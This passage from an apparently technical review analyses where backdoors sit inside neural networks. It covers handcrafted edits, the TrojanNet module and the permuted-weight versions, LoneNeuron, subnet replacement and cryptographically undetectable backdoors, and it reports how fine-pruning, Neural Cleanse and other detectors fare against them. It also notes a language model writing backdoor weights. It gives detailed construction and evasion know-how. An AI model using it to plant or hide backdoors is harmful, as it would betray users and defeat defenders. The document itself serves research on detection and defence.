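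The attacker has strong but incomplete control over the backdoor's location. Hong and colleagues fixed the number of neurons and a rule for choosing them, but the choice depended on which spare neurons happened to respond most to the trigger. A map of the chosen neurons would therefore show something about how an ordinary network happens to respond to the trigger.

An attacker can edit convolutional layers more directly. A filter responds most strongly to the part of an image that matches its own weights, so Hong and colleagues copied the trigger pattern into one channel of a few existing filters. They typically replaced one to three filters in the first layer, which has 32 filters in their network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then compared the layer's outputs with and without the trigger and used the average difference as the pattern for filters in the next layer.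 After the last convolutional layer, they edited the fully connected layers as before.

The researchers had little need to use those particular filters. When they switched off filters one at a time, they could alter about 90% of them individually with an accuracy loss of less than 5%. If the same share held in a layer of 32 filters, an attacker would have about 29 possible sites and 3,654 ways to choose three of them. Some of those combinations might reduce accuracy more than the individual tests suggest, but the attacker would still have many to choose from.

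For CIFAR-10 and face recognition, Hong and colleagues used a variant that leaves the convolutional filters unchanged. They adjusted the trigger's pixels until it caused a large difference in activations at a chosen internal layer, then edited only fully connected layers that come after it. The Trojaning Attack also fits the trigger to existing neurons, but it retrains the later layers instead of editing them by hand. The earlier layers of these networks help detect the trigger even though their weights are unchanged.

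### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning against both kinds of backdoor

To poison the networks, Hong and colleagues added a trigger to 5–20% of the training images and gave those images the target label. Most triggers were 4 × 4 pixel patterns in the lower right corner (a plain square, a checkerboard or random pixels), and one was a larger watermark. Before any defence was applied, the handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and the poisoned ones at least 93%. Clean accuracy in the handcrafted networks stayed within about three percentage points of the original.

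They then tried to remove the backdoors. They fine-tuned with five passes through clean data. For fine-pruning, which removes the filters least active on clean images, they pruned the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. The table gives attack success rates for the convolutional networks, with the poisoned network first and the handcrafted one second.

| Dataset and trigger | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
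|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 96% / 100% | 97% / 98% | 69% / 96% |
| SVHN, random | 98% / 99% | 97% / 97% | 80% / 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 99% / 99% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 98% / 97% | 82% / 88% | 93% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 99% / 96% | 85% / 89% | 96% / 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 98% / 81% |

Fine-tuning usually did slightly less harm to the handcrafted backdoors than to the poisoned ones, by up to six percentage points, though it did more harm to the handcrafted backdoor with the CIFAR-10 watermark. In the fully connected networks and the face network, the handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 95% of the time, and the poisoned ones at least 91%. Much of the handcrafted backdoors' resistance is by design, because fine-tuning adjusts a neuron's incoming weights only when the neuron is active on the training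 images, and the lowered biases keep the chosen neurons nearly inactive on clean ones. The result shows that an attacker can protect selected weights from clean training, but not that hand-edited backdoors are naturally harder to remove.

On SVHN, the handcrafted backdoors survived fine-pruning better, by 27 and 9 points, but on CIFAR-10 they survived it worse with all four triggers, by 5 to 17 points.

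Hong and colleagues deliberately avoided the filters that fine-pruning targets. After inserting a filter, they checked whether pruning would remove it, and if so they put the pattern in a different one. The SVHN result therefore shows that the assumption behind the defence does not hold for every backdoor, because a filter can carry the backdoor and still be active enough on clean images to stay in the network. The poisoned networks are better evidence about learned backdoors because no one had selected their filters. Pruning lowered the success of their backdoors on SVHN by 27 and 18 points, which suggests that training had put part of the backdoor in the kind of filters that fine-pruning removes.

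The difference in method may explain why the order reversed on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues inserted no filters there, so they had none to check against pruning. Instead, they fitted the trigger to the network's existing features, and its signal travels through whichever filters it activates. Some of those filters may be mostly inactive on clean images, so pruning could weaken the signal before it reached the edited layers. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two datasets also involve different networks and the fitted triggers differ from the fixed patterns in the poisoned models.

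Pruning lowered the attack success of the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks by surprisingly little, only 2 to 5 percentage points, whereas other researchers who used fine-pruning against BadNets on the same dataset reduced it to between 3% and 57%. The backdoors in Hong and colleagues' networks may have relied on filters that clean images also activate. Or the drop in clean accuracy may have reached the 5% limit before the responsible filters were pruned, which can easily happen in a network with few filters to spare. In either case, pruning is a poor test of the handcrafted backdoors because it barely weakened the learned ones.

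Cao, Jia and colleagues repeated the handcrafted attack on MNIST for *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* and got less favourable results. Their version succeeded 94.59% of the time, but its success rate fell as they pruned up to 28% of the layer's neurons. It also fell during fine-tuning for up to 50 passes over the full training set. The pruning result would be expected if their version included the lowered biases, which make the chosen neurons nearly inactive on clean images and therefore among the first to be pruned. Hong and colleagues pruned only convolutional filters, so their pruning could not remove the nearly inactive neurons in the fully connected layers.

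### Signs that a network has trained on the trigger

Hong and colleagues also compared the shape of the loss around the finished weights. Moving the weights θ a small distance t in some direction v changes the loss approximately as

L(θ + tv) ≈ L(θ) + t·(slope along v) + ½·t²·(curvature along v).

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction that curves most steeply. Earlier work found that this value is typically large when training has reached a minimum. A poisoned network has trained on both clean images and images with the trigger, so Hong and colleagues expected large values on both. A handcrafted network has trained only on clean images, so they expected a smaller value on images with the trigger.

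On clean images, the two kinds of network had broadly similar values. The table shows the average values for fully connected networks on images with the trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted | Poisoned, after fine-tuning | Handcrafted, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.87 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 2.51 |
| SVHN, square | 15.31 | 17.91 | 17.00 | 12.08 |
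| SVHN, checkerboard | 33.03 | 10.58 | 31.76 | 11.68 |
| SVHN, random | 10.40 | 1.21 | 13.55 | 4.21 |

In four of the five cases, the value was 3 to 77 times as large in the poisoned network. The exception was the plain square on SVHN. Hong and colleagues suspect that some ordinary training photographs contain similar squares, so even the handcrafted network had in effect trained on the trigger. If so, the exception fits their explanation.

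Each average comes from 100 calculations on 128 randomly chosen images, and for the handcrafted SVHN networks the standard deviation was more than 2.6 times the average, so a single measurement could easily mislead. Fine-tuning narrowed the largest gap from a factor of 77 to about 3 and reversed the order for the MNIST checkerboard. Missing training is also not the only possible cause of a low value. The curvature of a classifier's loss shrinks when the classifier is very confident, and strongly amplified weights could make a handcrafted network more confident than a poisoned one about images with the trigger. Still, the comparison revealed a difference in how the backdoors arose, without any information about which neurons carried them.

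Poisoned networks also tend to respond to patterns that the attacker never used. Hong and colleagues searched for small changes to clean images that would cause errors, cut out the resulting 4 × 4 patches and pasted them onto the whole test set. In fully connected SVHN networks, these patches produced the target class 70% to 97% of the time if the network was poisoned, and 18% or 19% if its backdoor was handcrafted. In fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, the rates were 44% to 91% and 13%. With ten classes, a patch that had no effect would produce the target class around 10% of the time. The difference was smaller in convolutional SVHN networks (44% to 47%, against 20% to 23%) and disappeared in convolutional CIFAR-10 networks.

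At least in the fully connected networks, training on poisoned data produced a detector for many related patterns, while hand editing produced a much narrower one. This matters for localization methods that first reconstruct the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, because the search is more likely to succeed when many triggers work. Such a method might find the responsible neurons in a poisoned network but miss them in a handcrafted one, even if both backdoors used the same number of neurons.

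Wu and Wang's pruning method may have a similar weakness. When they perturbed the weights of poisoned networks, the errors were concentrated in the target class. Hong and colleagues perturbed the images instead and found the same bias in poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, but not in handcrafted ones. A ranking based on that bias might therefore work only for backdoors learned in training, although perturbing images may not have the same effect as perturbing weights.

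### One neuron in each layer

In Hong and colleagues' networks, the edited neurons still receive signals from parts that no one edited. Cao and colleagues' own attack, with its path of one neuron per layer, removes that dependence. The first neuron on the path reads only the pixels that the trigger covers, and its output is

s₁ = max(0, λ − Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|),

where the sum runs over those pixels, xₙ is the pixel's value in the image, δₙ is its value in the trigger, wₙ is its weight and λ is a small positive number. An exact match gives λ. Any mismatch lowers the output, which reaches zero once the weighted mismatch is as large as λ. Each later neuron on the path takes input only from the one before it and multiplies the signal by a constant γ. In a network with L layers, the path finally adds λγ^(L−1) to the target class's score and subtracts the same amount from every other class.

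An ordinary image is very unlikely to activate this path. For a 4 × 4 trigger, with λ and the smallest weight both equal to 1 and with pixel values spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the probability is at most 2¹⁶/16!, or about 3 in a billion. Because real pixels are not independent, Cao and colleagues also counted how many test images activated the path in ten combinations of network and dataset, from MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across all ten, only one clean image activated it, while every image with the trigger did. Attack success was 100% throughout, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.68 points.

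Here the backdoor operates in the same place it was inserted. Removing the path's neurons ends the attack. Cao and colleagues proved that removing them leaves the network's output exactly the same for any image that does not activate the path. The path also recognizes the trigger and passes the signal on without relying on the rest of the network.

Cao and colleagues picked the backdoor's first neuron at random, and picked at random again in later layers whenever several neurons could receive the signal. The backdoor worked in every network they tested, so the chosen neurons were not specially suited to it. The researchers think the random choice may explain the larger accuracy losses on ImageNet, where the network is less able to do without an arbitrary neuron.

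They also made a version of the path that clean images activate, though far more weakly than images with the trigger do. Pruning the least active neurons did not reduce the backdoor's success. The backdoor still occupied one neuron per layer, so pruning failed only because ranking neurons by activity did not single out those neurons.

### One changed weight and an unchanged network

OneFlip looks even more localized, because the attacker changes a single weight and then fits the trigger to it. Li, Meng and colleagues chose a weight in the final classification layer that connects a neuron in the previous layer to the target class, so changing it directly affects that class's score. In their illustration, the weight rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, so the neuron adds 15 to the target class's score. The edit doubles the neuron's contribution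 and the trigger multiplies it by 100, so one changed weight is enough only because the trigger exploits features the network already has. The weight is also replaceable, since Li, Meng and colleagues altered the classification-layer weights of a ResNet-18 one by one, simulating the trigger with a raised activation, and found many that gave high attack success with little loss of clean accuracy.

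The number of changed weights is also a poor basis for comparing inserted backdoors with learned ones. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote new weights for a target model without running it or using any training data. Three such edits changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights and reached 100% success on the chosen triggers, so changing a tiny share of the weights was enough to insert a backdoor. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84%. But fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little in response to every example, including clean ones, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with the trigger. The 99.84% figure therefore doesn't show that the learned backdoor occupied almost the whole model.

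Changing weights directly does not always produce a small insertion site either. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) started from a trained network and searched for new weights that would add a backdoor while preserving its other predictions. They limited the size of the change to each weight, but not the number of weights changed. The average change was very small. The method lies between handcrafting and training, since the attacker sets only the limit and an optimization procedure distributes the changes. Hong and colleagues describe these changes as small, noise-like and spread over many weights, and argue that random noise can erase them. Hong and colleagues' own edits were fewer and larger. When they added enough noise to reduce a handcrafted network's accuracy by 5%, the backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time.

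An attacker who controls training can deliberately spread a backdoor across a network's neurons. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, examined 12 common attacks and found that those designed to hide the trigger in the image or in the network's activations still left prominent backdoor neurons. They then trained networks on a backdoor while repeatedly pruning the neurons most sensitive to changes in their input. The backdoor ended up associated with neurons throughout the network instead of a prominent few. Training on a trigger therefore commonly produces prominent backdoor neurons, but a network can learn a backdoor without them if the attacker keeps pruning them as they form.

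## TrojanNet: two attacks of one name, one with a separate module and one without

Two attacks from 2020, both called TrojanNet, are at opposite ends of the range of localization. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du et al., 2020) attaches a tiny separate network to an image classifier and leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged, so the whole backdoor is in the added network. *TrojanNet* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) adds no weights and instead trains one set to serve as both a visible network and a hidden one, with the hidden network reusing all the visible network's weights.

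### A detector beside the host

In Tang and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a 4 × 4 patch of black and white pixels at a fixed position in the image. They use only patterns with five black pixels and eleven white ones, which gives 16!/(5!·11!) = 4,368 possible triggers. The added module takes only those 16 pixels as input. It has four layers of eight neurons, followed by one output per trigger. It has about 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a widely used image classifier.

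Tang and colleagues trained the module before attaching it to any classifier. It learned to identify the triggers and to output zeros for anything else, including other black-and-white patterns and random pieces of photographs. In tests it identified every trigger, and its outputs stayed below 0.0001 for at least 99.85% of patches cut from ordinary images.

To attack a particular classifier (the host), the attacker assigns a trigger to each class they want to control and deletes the module's other outputs. A merge layer then combines the two networks:

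y = softmax((α·y_module + (1 − α)·y_host) / τ),

where y_host is the host's list of class probabilities, y_module is the module's list, α = 0.7 and τ = 0.1. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the host assigns a stop sign probabilities of 0.9 for "stop", 0.1 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". Without a trigger, the module outputs zeros, the scores inside the softmax are 2.7, 0.3 and 0, and the final probabilities are about 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06, so the answer is still "stop". Now suppose the image contains the trigger for "speed limit", and that this small patch doesn't affect the host. The module outputs 1 for that class, the scores become 2.7, 0.3 and 7, and "speed limit" gets a probability of about 0.985.

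The host contributes at most 3 to any score, while the module contributes 7 times its confidence. The module therefore determines the answer whenever its confidence exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time on classifiers for traffic signs, faces (two datasets) and ImageNet photographs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. It could also target every class at once, including all 1,000 in ImageNet. When Tang and colleagues used BadNets on the traffic-sign classifier, its success rate fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight. They suggest that fine-tuning on so much poisoned data weakened the attack. The module avoids this problem because the host doesn't have to learn anything.

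### Why a search of the host finds nothing

Deleting the module and the merge layer restores the original classifier exactly. Few learned backdoors are likely to be this easy to separate from the classifier, since training adjusts the same weights for the trigger and for ordinary images. Gu and colleagues ruled out this kind of separate-module design for BadNets.

An experimenter who studies only the host can switch off its neurons, one at a time or in large groups, or replace their activations with values from clean images, and the attack will still succeed because the module's output outweighs the host's. The experimenter could easily conclude that the backdoor is highly redundant and spread across the whole host, when the host contains none of it. Listing the network's parts would be more informative than any of these experiments because it would reveal the separate module.

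The attacker put the backdoor in a separate module, but training determined how trigger recognition is distributed across the module's 32 neurons. Studying those neurons would therefore reveal something about learning, but only in a tiny network that was never trained on another task.

Tang and colleagues also tested two detectors, Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, on the complete network, including the module. NeuronInspect looks for anomalies in maps of the pixels that most influence each class. Both detectors flagged networks backdoored with BadNets and the Trojaning Attack, but gave TrojanNet about the same score as a clean network. Both rely on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The researchers attribute TrojanNet's score to the module's training, which leaves its output almost zero on clean images and barely responsive to small changes,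 so the gradients don't point towards the trigger.

The scores may also be low because Neural Cleanse looks for one class that differs from the rest, and in Tang and colleagues' standard set-up every class has a trigger. That can't fully explain the scores, though, because the triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed for infected classes were as large as those for clean ones.

Methods that examine individual neurons did better. Tang and colleagues searched for the smallest input that strongly activated one of the module's neurons, and the result showed where in the image the trigger belongs. Liu, Li and colleagues report that Artificial Brain Stimulation also detects this attack. A compact backdoor is thus easy to find by testing each neuron, even though a search that starts from clean images can miss it completely.

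### LoneNeuron: one added neuron that depends on the host

Liu, Li and colleagues' own attack, LoneNeuron, has an even smaller insertion site but is less separate from the host. They add one neuron between the first convolutional layer's filters and the non-linear function that follows. The neuron takes one binary digit from each of 32 filter outputs and activates only if all 32 digits match a secret pattern. The probability that an ordinary image matches by chance is about one in 4.3 billion. The neuron then adds its output to that of the whole first layer, and the host's later layers turn this disturbance into a prediction of the attacker's class.

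The attack always succeeded on the image classifiers that Liu, Li and colleagues tested, and it did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs. On two speech-recognition datasets, it changed 73.9% and 75.4% of the targeted words.

Removing the added neuron restores the original host, as with Tang and colleagues' module. But LoneNeuron can also fail with the neuron intact if a user retrains the first layer, because its filters then produce different values for the same image and the old triggers no longer match the secret pattern. The backdoor's functional location therefore includes filters the attacker never changed, as well as later layers that carry the signal to the output. An attacker can also build a detector inside the host's own channels, without adding neurons.

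Even when a backdoor depends on a single known neuron, localization methods don't always find it. Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning stopped the LoneNeuron attack in a ResNet-18 after clean accuracy had fallen from 92.6% to 89.3%. In smaller networks for digits and traffic signs, the attack still had a 100% success rate after pruning had reduced clean accuracy to 20%.

Artificial Brain Stimulation also failed on LoneNeuron, even though the attack fits the method's one-neuron assumption. Liu, Li and colleagues specified which neuron to examine, but the method still couldn't reconstruct a trigger image that activated that neuron. It needs such an image to confirm a suspected backdoor.

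### Two networks in one set of weights

Guo and colleagues hide a second network by putting the weights of the visible network in a secret order, so the same weights define two different functions. For example, suppose a layer has one neuron with the weights (2, −1, 3), and the secret order puts the third weight first, then the first, then the second. The reordered weights are (3, 2, −1). For the input (1, 1, 0), the visible layer computes 2 − 1 = 1 and the reordered layer computes 3 + 2 = 5.

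In a full network, every layer has its own secret order, and a pseudo-random generator produces all of them from one short key. Training minimizes

L(w) = L_public(w) + L_secret(w_π),

where w is the set of weights, w_π is the same set in the secret order, and each L measures the errors on one task. Each training step changes a weight by the sum of two amounts, one that reduces errors in its visible position and one that reduces errors in its secret position.

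Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-18, on four image datasets at once, with a different key for each. They compared its accuracy with that of networks each trained on a single dataset.

| Dataset | One dataset per network | All four in the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.94% | 97.73% |
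| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.61% | 97.52% |

Even ten keys for the same dataset lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100, which suggests that a network of this size has a lot of spare capacity.

Separate malicious software on the device must activate the hidden network, because no image can. The software supplies the key and reorders the weights, either while loading the model or later in memory. The device then runs a different classifier, which might identify people instead of traffic signs.

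This attack doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor used so far, in which a trigger in the input is enough. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, calls it a "different backdoor strategy" and treats the key as the trigger. The attack is more like a hidden file than like BadNets, because the key reveals a whole second model instead of forcing one chosen output. If the software reordered the weights whenever the camera saw a certain pattern, the device as a whole would have an ordinary backdoor. But the part that recognized the pattern would be in the software, so examining the weights would not find it.

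### "Which weights hold the backdoor?" has no useful answer

Every reordered weight in Guo and colleagues' network serves both the secret task and the visible one, so looking for the weights that serve the secret task doesn't narrow the search. Looking for neurons doesn't help either. Even if the secret task depended on just one neuron in the hidden network, that neuron's weights would belong to many visible neurons, because they come from positions scattered throughout a visible layer. Ablation and activation patching also require a run of the secret task to disrupt, which an experimenter can't produce without the key.

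Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations using stored averages. Each key needs its own set of averages, so the hidden network's set can belong to it alone, and an extra set in the file would reveal a hidden task. Guo and colleagues also tested a type of normalization that stores no averages. With it, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 92.84% when the network shared its weights with a CIFAR-100 task, compared with 93.35% alone.

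Guo and colleagues also proved that detecting a hidden network is NP-complete when the defender suspects a particular secret task and has labelled examples of it. The defender must decide whether any reordering of the weights brings the average error on those examples below a chosen threshold. No algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The theorem is about the worst case. Its proof encodes logical and ordering puzzles as very simple linear models, so a method for finding the right order would also solve the puzzles. The proof doesn't show that a typical ResNet-50 with a hidden task is hard to recognize, so the paper's claim that detection is "computationally infeasible" goes further than what was proved.

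A more basic problem with the defender's question is that a suitable order can exist even when nobody has hidden anything. Guo and colleagues trained one network only on CIFAR-100 and another only on CIFAR-10, then reordered the first network's weights to match the second's as closely as possible. The reordered network reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This is possible because an order can contain a lot of information. By the paper's count, a single convolutional layer of ResNet-50 can have about 10^152,336 orders, so specifying one takes roughly 500,000 bits. In the benign network, the chosen order supplies the information needed for CIFAR-10. A secret key of a few hundred bits can't contain that much, so if a short key produces an accurate second classifier, someone must have trained the weights for it. Evidence of a hidden network therefore has to include the key, not just the fact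 that some order works.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger kind of result, about networks an attacker would produce instead of specially constructed hard cases. They describe two main kinds of backdoor, which differ greatly in how localized they are.

One backdoor can be added to any classifier and resembles Tang and colleagues' module. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a circuit that overrides the classifier when one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. Someone who can only run the network has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the original. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point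 out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that inspecting the weights easily reveals the circuit. A defender who finds it can delete it but still can't produce a working trigger, so knowing a backdoor's exact location and rule may not be enough to activate it.

The other backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer,

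f(x) = Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)),

whose answer is the sign of f(x). The values g_i and b_i are drawn at random and never trained. Training sets only the output weights w_i. The attacker runs this training honestly but interferes with the random draw. They pick a secret direction s and draw each g_i so that g_i·s is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn plus some number of whole turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ,

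f(x + s) ≈ −f(x),

and the classification flips for any input that isn't very close to the boundary between the classes.

All the hidden units take part in the same way, and the equation holds for any output weights. So even if a defender retrains the output layer or prunes units by setting their w_i to zero, adding s will still reverse the sign of whatever remains. Removing 51 of the 100 equal units stopped the attack in the earlier example, but here the defender would have to remove every unit, which would also destroy the classifier.

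Goldwasser and colleagues proved that distinguishing these g_i from honest random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm solves those problems, and they base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on related ones. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can reliably locate the backdoor in tampered networks and find nothing in clean ones, because such a method would also detect tampering.

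The guarantee covers a narrow class of models. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). In both versions the first layer stays random, whereas in ordinary deep networks every layer is trained. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could still work after further training. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract the two to get s, then expose the backdoor by checking whether every g_i·s is close to a half-integer.

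The backdoor in the cosine network may also give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's. Their own construction works in deep networks and gives the attacker a provable advantage, but it still requires a random, untrained first layer. It also has a different effect, making very different inputs produce almost the same output.

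In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the ReLU result to trained image classifiers. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce those noisy weights, so the proof doesn't compare the backdoored network with the original. They only conjecture that detecting their own attack on modern classifiers is infeasible.

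*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that data poisoning can't give an attacker the same advantage as a signature backdoor if the trigger rule affects training only through the labels. If training on a set of labelled examples produces a network that recognizes triggers, a defender with an equally large set can train an equally good recognizer the same way. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof relies on the defender being able to obtain representative examples of triggers, which may be difficult in practice.

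Kaneko also tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

The theorem separates learned backdoors from some inserted ones by whether a defender can learn the trigger rule, but it doesn't show which neurons would carry a learned backdoor. Direct insertion isn't tied to any location either. It can produce any degree of localization, from a module outside the host to a backdoor that uses every hidden unit.

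## Subnet replacement: overwriting a few channels in each layer

An attacker can overwrite part of a network instead of adding to it and still get a backdoor almost as separate from the rest of the network as Tang and colleagues' added module. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the Subnet Replacement Attack, in which the attacker trains a very narrow network to recognize the trigger, then writes its weights over a few channels in each layer of an ordinary image classifier. The attacker needs to know the classifier's architecture but not its weights.

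### Training the chain and cutting it off

The narrow network is a chain with the same sequence of layers as the host, but usually with only one channel in each. For an image x it outputs a single number s(x). Qi and colleagues train it by minimizing the average of

(s(x) − 0)² + λ(s(T(x)) − a)²,

where T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, a is a large number such as 20, and λ sets how much the second term counts. A well-trained chain outputs about 0 for ordinary images and about 20 for images with the trigger. The host plays no part in this training, so the attacker can train one chain and reuse it in any network with that architecture.

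*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used a slightly wider chain for VGG16, with one channel in each of the first seven convolutional layers, two in each of the other six, and one neuron in each of three fully connected layers. Across ten VGG16 networks, the attack succeeded 96.01% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.31 points. The later version mostly uses one channel per layer. Qi and colleagues put the chain's share of VGG16 at less than 0.05%.

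To insert a one-channel chain, the attacker picks one channel in each layer of the host and replaces the weights that link each chosen channel to the next with the chain's weights. The attacker then sets the weights between the chain and the rest of the host to zero, in both directions. Finally, the attacker connects the chain's last neuron to the target class with a weight of 1 and to every other class with a weight of 0.

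The chain's output is therefore added to the target class's score. In the paper's illustration, the host scores an image of a car 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". If the image has the trigger, the chain adds 20 to the "bird" score, raising it to 22, and the answer becomes "bird". Without the trigger, the chain adds nothing and the answer is still "car".

### How much of a layer the attack changes

Several of VGG16's later layers take in 512 channels and produce 512. Each pair of input and output channels has its own 3 × 3 block of weights. Each of these layers therefore has 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights, of which a one-channel chain uses 9.

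Isolating the chain takes far more changes. Disconnecting the chain's output channel from the host's 511 input channels requires setting 511 × 9 = 4,599 weights to zero. Disconnecting the host's 511 output channels from the chain's input channel requires zeroing another 4,599.

| | One-channel chain | Two-channel chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the chain | 9 | 36 |
| Weights set to zero | 9,198 | 18,360 |
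| Share of the layer's weights changed | 0.39% | 0.78% |

If a chain of width w passes through a layer with n channels on each side, the chain makes up (w/n)² of the layer's weights, and the weights set to zero make up 2(w/n)(1 − w/n). Over all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a one-channel chain contains 135 weights, while the whole edit, including the zeros, changes about 70,800 of 14.7 million weights, or 0.5%.

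The size of the insertion site therefore depends heavily on whether we count the zeroed weights. They are part of the edit but carry no signal when the trigger appears, so an ablation experiment would find only the chain's channels.

### Attack success and damage to the host

For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture and attacked them all with the same chain. For ImageNet, they took one pretrained network of each architecture and attacked it ten times, each time putting the chain in a randomly chosen position. The trigger was a small picture of a phoenix. The table gives medians over each set of ten attacks and the range of losses from the paper's supplementary results.

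| Host | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Smallest to largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 100.00% | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 | 1.36 to 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 | 5.85 to 19.30 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 99.92% | 1.28 | 0.58 to 4.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 | 2.27 to 18.35 |
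| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 | 7.78 to 32.91 |

Accuracy loss varied widely among the ten ResNet-110 networks, so the median is a poor summary. Six lost less than 4 percentage points and a seventh lost 7.7. The other three fell from 92% to 69%, from 91% to 58% and from 93% to 28%, which raises the average loss to 14.6 points. The backdoor worked just as well in these three, with a success rate of 99.83% in the network that fell to 28%.

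Qi and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall because the host relied on the replaced channels, or because the chain responds slightly to clean images and pushes some of them towards the target class. The ImageNet experiment helps separate these causes because only the chain's position changed. The chain receives no input from the host's other channels, so its output for a given image is the same in every position. The spread from 2 to 18 points in ResNet-101 must therefore come from differences in what the replaced channels did.

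The same explanation probably holds for the three ResNet-110 networks that collapsed, although their hosts also differed, and some may have been easier to mislead with a small unwanted signal. Width also matters. VGG16 has between 64 and 512 channels in each convolutional layer, but layers in the first third of a standard ResNet-110 have only 16, so replacing one channel there changes about 12% of a layer's weights. A ResNet also repeatedly adds a block's input to its output, channel by channel, so the chain has to keep the same channel through a long run of layers. If that channel matters to the host, the damage affects the whole run.

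In VGG16, an attacker can overwrite almost any channel in each layer with little loss of accuracy. The same is usually true of ResNet-110, but not always, and an attacker who hasn't examined the weights can't tell in advance. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off neurons one at a time before choosing which to edit. In every MobileNet-V2 network, losing one channel per layer noticeably reduced accuracy.

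These losses are evidence of how training distributes ordinary recognition, not backdoors. An experimenter could learn much the same by deleting the channels without replacing them.

### Why the chain's position is uninformative

A one-channel chain can take 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹) different routes through VGG16's convolutional layers. Qi and colleagues tried only ten random positions in each ImageNet network, but the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in every one. Position makes so little difference because the chain has its own trigger detector and route to the output, and doesn't use anything the host network learned about images.

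An analyst who found the chain would therefore have found channels that the attacker picked at random. They wouldn't be the ones that respond most to the trigger in a clean network, as they partly are in Hong and colleagues' attack, and there is no reason to expect training on poisoned data to pick them. The backdoor runs through every layer because the attacker built the chain with the same sequence of layers as the host, so its presence in every layer is no more informative.

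The chain's width is slightly more informative, because gradient descent, the usual training method, found a way to detect the phoenix trigger with one channel per layer. A backdoor for that trigger can therefore be very small, though a network not limited to one channel per layer might use many more.

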